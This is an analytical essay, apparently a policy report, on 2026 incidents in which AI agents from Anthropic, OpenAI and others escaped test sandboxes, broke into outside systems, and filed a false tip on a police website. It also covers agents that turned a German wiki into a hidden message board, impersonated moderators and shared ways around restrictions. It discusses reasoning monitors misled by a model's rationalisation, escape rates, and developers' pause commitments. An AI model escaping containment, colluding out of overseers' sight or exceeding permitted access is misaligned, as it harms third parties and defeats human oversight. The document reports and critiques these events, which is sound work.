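Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is almost useless for judging how a model behaves when it finds an open connection, because Anthropic searched every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, and in most of them Claude probably never did.

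Anthropic's first scan also missed a set of tests with internet access, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. The tests included the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Preparing for METR's investigation was therefore useful in itself. The incident also suggests that giving a model a reliable way to abort a task would be an inexpensive precaution.

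Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own model, and the four known incidents may have been easier to detect than any it missed.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

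In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends). Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misled about their surroundings and mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

Mythos 5's record seemed to support this. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

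By September, Anthropic no longer believed that this was an innocent misunderstanding. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without what came before, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

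Anthropic now blames biased reasoning (the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue) and recklessness (the model is willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). The company writes of its July account that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

One encouraging detail from July also looks weaker now that Anthropic has rerun the episode in which a research model stopped when it recognised a real target. In the reruns, the model usually continued its attack. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because the model that stopped was its newest.

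The new explanation makes containment more important, because a reckless model will keep looking for gaps after the connection is sealed. If the models had only been confused, sealing the connection and writing clearer instructions would have solved most of the problem.

The Mythos 5 incident also exposes a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning, which are central to OpenAI's repairs. Anthropic tested its own new reasoning monitors on the record of the incident. They would have missed the attack because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the same behaviour.

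A supplier's misconfiguration is less embarrassing than a reckless product, so a company worried only about its image would have had reason to keep the July version. Anthropic revised it, which is some evidence that the company corrects itself. But Anthropic had already agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, so it could expect someone else to reach the same conclusion.

### What a 1.5% escape rate means

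After the incidents, Anthropic built tests to measure how often its models would repeat this behavior. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating correctly that their environment was simulated. This makes it unclear how well these rates would carry over to the real internet.

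Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a sandbox-escape rate of 1.5% on tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because it comes from different tests and measures different behaviour.

The 1.5% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers chose tasks in which escape was the only way to succeed, whereas most customers give a model work that it can do honestly. If one ordinary task in 1,000 could be completed only by escaping, and the model never escaped during the others, a 1.5% rate would mean about 15 escapes in every million tasks. Production safeguards might block some of those.

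A low escape rate is a bigger concern in developers' own hacking tests than for customers, because the tests can contain many impossible tasks and run each one many times. At a rate of 1.5%, 1,000 attempts at such tasks would produce about 15 escapes. Even 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of producing at least one, if the attempts don't influence each other. A developer that expects to run thousands of attempts should therefore plan for the sandbox to fail.

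### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), was published on 9 October and did not involve Irregular. It reported that Claude had misused real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a payment or an access token, or submitted a sensitive form when it should have stopped.

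The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

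Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. Its assessment of the harm seems right. In most of the cases, Anthropic says, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. In September the company had called the misbehaviour in the break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but the October cases suggest that milder forms of it also appear in everyday work.

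Realism is also a weaker excuse here than in a hacking test. A tester can find out whether a model can fill in a form by using a saved copy of the page whose submit button sends nothing. Making these copies for thousands of random pages would take some work, but much less than building a realistic simulated company for a model to hack.

*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. The article also says that Anthropic found the problems during the review it began in July, and that it doesn't yet consider its alignment training sufficient for web search and computer use.

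The suspension is better evidence than the July halt that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. It gave up a direct way of testing web search and computer use, which customers pay for, even though the known harm was slight and the Philadelphia police hadn't noticed anything. But the company could still test its models on saved web pages, and a second embarrassment after the summer's break-ins would have been worse than the first.

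### A test provider with nothing to sell

AISI deliberately put models on the open internet in its July test. AISI sells no models, so if its containment in that test was as weak as the companies', commercial pressure can't be the only cause of weak containment.

The results depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. The runs weren't fully independent, though. One agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The OpenAI model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

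In some runs, an error in AISI's own instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted area. AISI had also told the agents which networks they were allowed to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. But AISI writes that faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to succeed honestly.

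AISI's decision is harder to defend because the evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face break-in. AISI still put GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models responsible, on the open internet. Willison was surprised that there was no network sandboxing and found the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising". *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that other observers made the same complaint, but also notes that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, released some of the prompts it had used.

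AISI may have seen the Hugging Face incident as a problem with leaky sandboxes, and therefore irrelevant to a test that was meant to be online. It may also have planned the evaluation weeks earlier. Either way, AISI continued after a public warning with no commercial reason to hurry. OpenAI may still have put speed first, but continuing after a warning is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it would be if only companies did it.

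AISI faces some pressure too, because its staff want thorough results in time to be useful and need developers to keep giving them access to unreleased models. But it responded much as Anthropic did. It restricted internet access and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What kinds of weakness these were

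The table sorts the cases by the four kinds of weak containment. Irregular's case appears twice because leaving a connection open and failing to notice it are different failings.

| Weakness | Most likely kind | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's environment was online | Honest mistake | It saved almost nothing and could spoil the test |
| Nobody noticed for months | Underinvestment | Routine checks would probably have found it |
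| Claude worked on live websites | Design choice, with underinvestment in limits | Anthropic wanted models online but didn't reliably stop them from submitting forms |
| AISI allowed open internet access | Design choice, continued after a warning | AISI wanted realism and didn't reconsider after OpenAI's announcement |

None of these cases includes anything like the OpenAI emails, in which executives reportedly gave a release date as their reason for continuing. Morris reports that researchers think the methods for securing test environments are largely understood, but that cost and competition can discourage developers from using them. This could plausibly explain why a developer would not use air-gapped networks or realistic simulated targets, but it is a poor explanation for the open connection at Irregular, which someone could have found in minutes.

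The cases do support a different part of the critics' argument, about who bears the harm, because both organisations protected themselves better than they protected outsiders. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, but nobody made sure that the tests were cut off from everyone else's systems. AISI isolated its agents from the rest of its own infrastructure but left them able to reach the public.

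Profit can't explain that at AISI. It may be a habit from ordinary computer security, which focuses on keeping intruders out of one's own systems, and people may also worry most about harm to themselves. Neither explanation depends on a race between companies, so slowing the race wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

Outsourcing a test can make the imbalance worse. A small testing company can't pay for as much damage as a large developer, and each can blame the other when something goes wrong. The contracts between Irregular and its four customers would show who had agreed to check the connection and whether anyone had declined to pay for the check.

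## Whether written commitments stopped any work

OpenAI halted some work under its safety framework in August 2026, when it concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This is the clearest case that year of a written commitment interrupting training or testing. OpenAI's other halts followed escapes and break-ins, which don't trigger a halt under its framework.

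Critics have looked for a case where OpenAI continued a test that its policy required it to stop. But the policy rarely requires a test to stop, which makes it hard to catch the company breaking its commitments.

### What the frameworks require before release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the company's obligations on what a model is able to do, and treats the model's behaviour mainly as evidence of those abilities. It aims to prevent "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so breaking into one company falls far short of the threshold.

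The table lists the main duties that apply before release. The Anthropic row describes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026. The Google DeepMind row is based on METR's comparison, which used version 3.0 of the company's framework.

| Framework | Trigger | Duty before release | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls during development, and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Chief executive or a delegate | None, because nothing has to stop |
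| OpenAI, "Critical" | Model can attack well-defended systems by itself (full wording below) | Halt further development | Chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Model could cause catastrophic harm | Do not train or deploy it | Anthropic | Measures that keep risk below "acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations | Halt development if mitigations are not ready | Google DeepMind | Appropriate mitigations are in place |

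At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The leaders responsible for release dates therefore also decide whether to halt development, although the board may reverse their decisions.

The conditions for resuming work are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the safeguards sections specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it promised instead that its monitors would catch, for example, 99% of serious escape attempts, outsiders could ask for the results.

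Under one clause, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it must check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The repair of 5 and 6 July arguably met that duty. The response to the June alert is harder to reconcile with it, because staff investigated and then let the test continue without any known review. But even a thorough review could have ended with a decision to continue the test.

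Critics have a more promising argument in the duties that apply at the "High" level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", so it had to maintain appropriate security controls throughout the model's development. The controls it lists include isolating workloads, giving each user only the access needed, and patching known flaws. Yet it gave many agents one shared login, and on 19 July agents escaped a compartment through a flaw that was already public. OpenAI could answer that no patching programme catches everything and that it wrote the list largely with human intruders and thieves in mind. Even if it fell short, its duty was to fix the controls, and the framework sets no deadline for this.

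### Whether the July models were "Critical"

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, several AI safety advocates argued that its models had already crossed the company's highest danger level. A model is Critical for hacking if it can do either of these things:

- with tools but no human help, find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"
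- given only a high-level goal, plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets"

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that the internal-only model appeared to meet this definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer the question, but its spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

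The July facts only partly meet the condition about finding flaws. The agents had tools, exploited previously unknown flaws, and had no human help. But Johnson conceded that "all severity levels" is open to dispute, because it might require flaws that give control over the core of an operating system. The requirement of "many" critical systems fits the facts less well. The agents broke into OpenAI's package service, Hugging Face and one other outside service, and a site that hosts AI models is not obviously a critical system in the way a power grid is.

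The condition about planning attacks fits better. The agents chose Hugging Face, worked out how to attack it and did so, although nobody had asked them to attack any company. Whether their strategy was "novel" depends on the definition. Researchers who studied the attack thought its techniques were old, but OpenAI's examples of novel operations include those with "novel zero-days or novel methods of command-and-control". Zero-days are previously unknown flaws, and command-and-control is how an attacker directs an operation remotely. The agents used zero-days and coordinated through their improvised message board, so their strategy was novel by OpenAI's examples.

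This leaves the question of whether the agents attacked "hardened targets". They got into Hugging Face partly with login details that its users had left exposed, so that breach is weak evidence that they could defeat a well-defended system. OpenAI's own sandbox is a better example of a hardened target, since the company had tested it and thought it was secure. If the sandbox counts, the advocates have a good case.

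It shouldn't matter much that about 700 agents joined the attack, while the threshold is about what "a model" can do. OpenAI's tests are supposed to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of a model, and such an attacker could also run hundreds of copies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, also supports the advocates' case. Its top tier for hacking uses the same wording as "Critical" and adds examples. Three of them fairly describe what happened in July: the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws, "self-directed campaign orchestration" and long operations without human intervention.

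### How OpenAI later used the threshold

OpenAI has since applied the Critical label to a different model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

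On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and called it the first model with that designation. The internal-only model that did most of the damage in July had therefore not received it.

The evidence for Astra was more systematic. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, and found and used two unknown flaws during a newer version of the test. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Both were probably much better defended than the parts of Hugging Face that the agents entered. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems either, so OpenAI may have interpreted "many" loosely or relied on the condition about attacks.

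The bigger inconsistency is that OpenAI seems to have applied a different burden of proof to each model. It tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, and it had written in its governance framework that it sometimes treated models as over a threshold for that reason. After July, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out that level for the internal-only model. Perhaps it had test results showing that the model failed against better-defended targets, in which case publishing them would answer Wildeford.

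A Critical rating in late July would have changed little, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal-only model on 25 July anyway. It would have mattered more on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests despite knowing that agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to take over the package service. But a model that automates finding and exploiting flaws may only rate High, so OpenAI could have restarted the tests in good faith without breaching the halt clause, which is a serious weakness in the clause.

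### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

Critics, including the Midas Project, had already complained in February 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring its framework. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had become the company's first to reach the High level for hacking. The critics said that OpenAI had not added the protections the framework requires at that level against misalignment, meaning a model acting harmfully by itself. Such protections include monitoring the model's actions, restricting its internet access and sandboxing it.

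According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the extra protections were needed only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

The position of the words "in conjunction with" favours the critics. The framework lists risks in one column and the safeguards that OpenAI must apply in another. The phrase appears only in the risk column, where OpenAI warns that an autonomous model might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy.

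OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. A company might reasonably think a safeguard unnecessary where the risk it addresses is absent. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in models that are High or Critical. But if OpenAI meant autonomy to be a condition, it could easily have said so beside the requirement. Outsiders can't rely much on a commitment that a company can narrow after a model has triggered it.

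The July agents worked for days without direction, so the argument about autonomy no longer applied. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnson asked. OpenAI might still argue that a hacking test is not a "deployment", since it distinguished internal deployments from training runs in its August account of its monitoring. The framework doesn't specify whether tens of thousands of agents in a test count as large-scale internal use. If they don't, a model could have more protection when it helps staff write code than when OpenAI asks it to hack with its usual safeguards off.

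The dispute is also evidence that OpenAI anticipated this danger. Its April 2025 risk column describes fairly well what its agents did fifteen months later.

### The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused and restored

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's new model for long tasks often kept trying to get past the limits of its sandbox, and OpenAI paused internal use of it, apparently without any outside pressure. The company built a new monitoring system and restored limited access some weeks before it described the episode publicly on 20 July. OpenAI gives an example of the behaviour from an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

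The pause counts against the view that OpenAI stops only when the public is watching. It came before the Hugging Face scandal, and no outsider knew about the model's behaviour, so none could have demanded it. It was a fairly small sacrifice, since it applied to staff use of one model. It wasn't a response to the framework's halt clause, which applies only to Critical models.

The restart is easier to criticise. OpenAI tested the monitors by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also said there had been no serious circumvention since it restored access. Critics object that no published standard governed the decision, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led OpenAI to keep the model switched off.

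The test may also have been too small to establish a low miss rate. If the "small set" contained 20 serious cases and the monitors caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. The cases would also need to resemble what the model might do next, whereas OpenAI replayed things the model had already done.

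Before pausing a model, a developer could commit to a simple standard for resuming, which would set the number of new test cases, the share of serious ones that the monitors must catch, and who decides what counts as serious. OpenAI may have had such a standard internally, but the Critical clause also lacks one. It lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate.

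### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

A firmer commitment might make biased evaluations more likely. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued in February 2026, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic's old policy had created pressure to judge models to be below its danger thresholds. If finding a model too capable would stop the company's main project, the people who assess it have a strong reason to resolve doubts by placing it below the threshold. They can do this without lying, by asking for another test or interpreting "many" strictly.

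PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The policy's 2025 version still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

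Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, dropping the general commitment to pause. The company said the change kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. Mowshowitz also writes that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, now prefers aspirational goals to specific promises.

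Some people had relied on the old wording. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said as much more than a dozen times, and had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises that they didn't consider binding.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure is convincing, and OpenAI's silence about its internal-only model is what one would expect if it were right. But the argument doesn't show that developers should stop promising to pause. The pressure exists because the company that a pause would hurt also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold for one. Having an outside body decide would relieve much of the pressure without dropping the promise.

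The Astra case is some evidence against Karnofsky's view. OpenAI put its model in the highest category, even though this delayed parts of the model's development and release. But the delay was short, and OpenAI may have expected that. A company that expected the label to stop a model for a year might have been much slower to apply it.

Anthropic rewrote its promise openly, five months before it discovered that its models had broken into other companies' systems, so the change doesn't show that a commitment gave way during a test. The company stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day of the discovery, and in October it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic was evidently still willing to halt work without the general promise, but outsiders now have less to hold it to if it decides not to.

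OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

### What OpenAI's pauses covered

OpenAI's training pauses are the best evidence that the company will slow down for safety. Each pause covered only part of the company's work, though news reports often treated them as a general stop.

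| What OpenAI paused | How long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face incident, and later also the evidence about Astra |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Stronger safety and security requirements |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with each piece resuming when it met them | Astra might be Critical |
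| Training of its most capable models | About four weeks, from late September | An escape on 20 September |

A written commitment clearly influenced the decision about Astra. OpenAI cited its framework and acted within a day of its assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI knew Astra's results, so it could probably have kept quiet for a while.

The company was also under heavy pressure at the time. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes American lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill that same week. An announcement that showed the framework working would have been welcome publicity, and both motives may have been present.

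It is doubtful that OpenAI did everything the framework required. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards, but the company paused only the Astra work that fell below its new security rules. OpenAI could argue that it specified those safeguards by listing them on 7 August, in which case the halt could end almost as soon as it began. The clause is badly drafted and permits that reading, but few people would understand a promise to halt that way.

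OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, Axios reports. In a post on 1 September, the company set out what Astra's safeguards had to achieve and declared them good enough for release. It released the model two days later, which left outsiders almost no time to examine the standard first.

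Test results supported that judgement. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to. The framework gives no figure for either behaviour or ease of monitoring, so a reader can't tell whether a model that behaves better but is harder to monitor satisfies it.

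The framework had less to do with the two-week pause. In August OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but in September it said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its systems. The framework doesn't require a pause after an incident, so OpenAI seems to have made the decision under the pressure of events. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold.

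Sam Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases. This limited the immediate loss of revenue. But *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business article, reports that investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth, which was well behind Anthropic's. Even a modest delay was unwelcome. The article also reports that sceptics online suspected the pause was marketing, or worried that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. There is no evidence that this happened, but an outsider couldn't easily tell.

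OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. On 20 September, one of its internal research models escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed and that OpenAI linked the second pause to this escape in its incident report. OpenAI had overestimated how well its research systems could contain its models, whether or not this model belonged to the restarted run.

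Public pressure probably contributed to the September pause as well. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to revelations, in the same few days, about agents and government websites. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had told staff earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, so he was considering a slowdown before the escape. It also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI could use the idle machines to serve customers, a training pause may have been a little less expensive than usual.

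An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that training would resume "only when we are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place. Only OpenAI could judge this condition too, since an outside inspector has no way to test the company's confidence. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access for the models. An inspector could, however, test whether a model can reach the internet.

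## What developers disclosed, and when

An inspector could check whether OpenAI's models can still reach the internet, but most of the evidence of what went wrong in 2026 is in the developers' own records. The public learned of a failure when the company, a victim or an outsider who had time to search chose to publish it. Critics suspect that companies disclose failures only when silence no longer helps them. Economists have studied the choice to disclose since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their work helps explain why a developer's silence is hard to interpret.

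### When silence is bad news

Suppose every developer has a safety record worth between 0 and 100 points, with all scores equally common, and can prove its score. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) gave versions of this "unravelling" argument. If it held for AI companies, nobody would need a disclosure law, because outsiders would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent.

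Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails when some firms have nothing to report and outsiders can't tell which. Suppose that only 75 of 100 developers know their scores. Unravelling then stops at about 33 points, and the 25 developers that know they scored lower stay silent. Those 25 average about 17 points and the 25 with unknown scores average 50, so the silent group averages about 33. A developer that scored 30 therefore looks better if it stays silent than if it discloses its score.

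More generally, if a share *p* of developers know their scores, those who score below √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)) of the maximum stay silent. Even if 96% know, the cut-off is about 17 points.

When an AI company doesn't know what its models have done, it hasn't searched its records. Anthropic didn't know until late July that its models had broken into three organisations, so its silence before then was innocent, but nobody outside the company could have distinguished it from a cover-up.

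In Dye's model, a company learns information by chance, whereas an AI company decides how hard to look for incidents. Better monitoring finds more incidents that it must either report or hide, so a company that expects bad news has a reason not to look. A developer also can't easily prove a clean record, because publishing logs can prove that an escape happened, but no single log can show that there were no others.

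Publishing can also bring lawsuits and bad press. If that harm were equivalent to losing 10 points, the cut-off in the example would rise from 33 points to about 44. Even if every developer knew its score, those scoring below 20 would not publish.

OpenAI has faced something like this penalty. The company reportedly admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and California's complaint uses that admission as an allegation against it. A rival that never counted such incidents would have no number to admit. Ranking companies by their published incidents makes the penalty worse, because the companies that search hardest and report most will seem the most dangerous.

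### How long disclosure took

A long gap between an event and its publication can mean that the company didn't notice the event, or that it noticed but didn't tell anyone. The table separates these two cases where the dates allow. The dates for the tests run by Irregular come mainly from Constantin, and the dates for the wiki come from the researchers' own report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

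| Case | Event (2026) | Company aware | Those affected told | Made public | First revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found it itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Irregular tests: Anthropic | May | 23 July | Unknown | Late July | Anthropic |
| Irregular tests: OpenAI | May | Late July | Unknown | By August, exact date unknown | OpenAI |
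| Irregular tests: Meta | May | Late July | Unknown | By August, exact date unknown | Meta |
| Irregular tests: Google | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | Bloomberg; Google confirmed it |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May–2 July | Probably 21 June | Wiki's host not contacted by 9 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Unknown | October, exact date unknown | 9 October | Anthropic |

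OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering its involvement. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the public and the authorities, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

The Irregular cases are a better test of candour, because one open connection caused all four and Irregular told the developers about it at roughly the same time. Anthropic published within days, although it had to search its test records first. Google's case came out about seven weeks later. Google may have needed time to trace and contact the three companies its model had broken into, but investigation time alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

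Contrary to the unravelling argument, Google's silence apparently didn't look suspicious even after three other customers of Irregular had spoken, because outsiders couldn't know that Irregular had warned Google too. Dye's model describes this situation, and Irregular could have ended it in August by publishing the number of developers affected.

Anthropic's disclosure of the police tip is the best evidence in the table of a company volunteering something embarrassing. The police site had marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic could reasonably have expected nobody to notice. Anthropic published the incident 83 days after it happened, but without the date Anthropic found the tip, it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection.

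### The German wiki

In late August, researchers working with the Nightingale collective searched the internet for traces of rogue AI agents. They found that agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. The wiki was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

These agents were doing timed research tasks, not a hacking test. Each task usually had five questions, on subjects such as American wages. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and, after a long break, only 65 seconds for a follow-up. The agents were supposed to read the web without posting anything, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to share answers.

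Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator began clearing up in early June, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Others impersonated the site's moderators or shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The editing stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

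Reports differ on the number of posts, mainly because they count different things. The researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents across several sites, most of them on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts DseWiki's share at roughly 17,000, which is consistent with Reuters' "more than 15,000". The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* wrongly places all 18,000 on DseWiki. The 18,000 figure is itself a minimum, because some sites don't keep very short edits and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

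The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves that the agents were OpenAI's, because an agent can call itself anything and many companies use the same service. But OpenAI confirmed its role the day after the report.

Others then started searching, and Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators had each found more than ten further sites. One counted 18, and the Nightingale researchers counted 23. Axios cautioned in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that most of the finds were small and that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. Satter and Seetharaman described the behaviour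 as closer to spam than to hacking.

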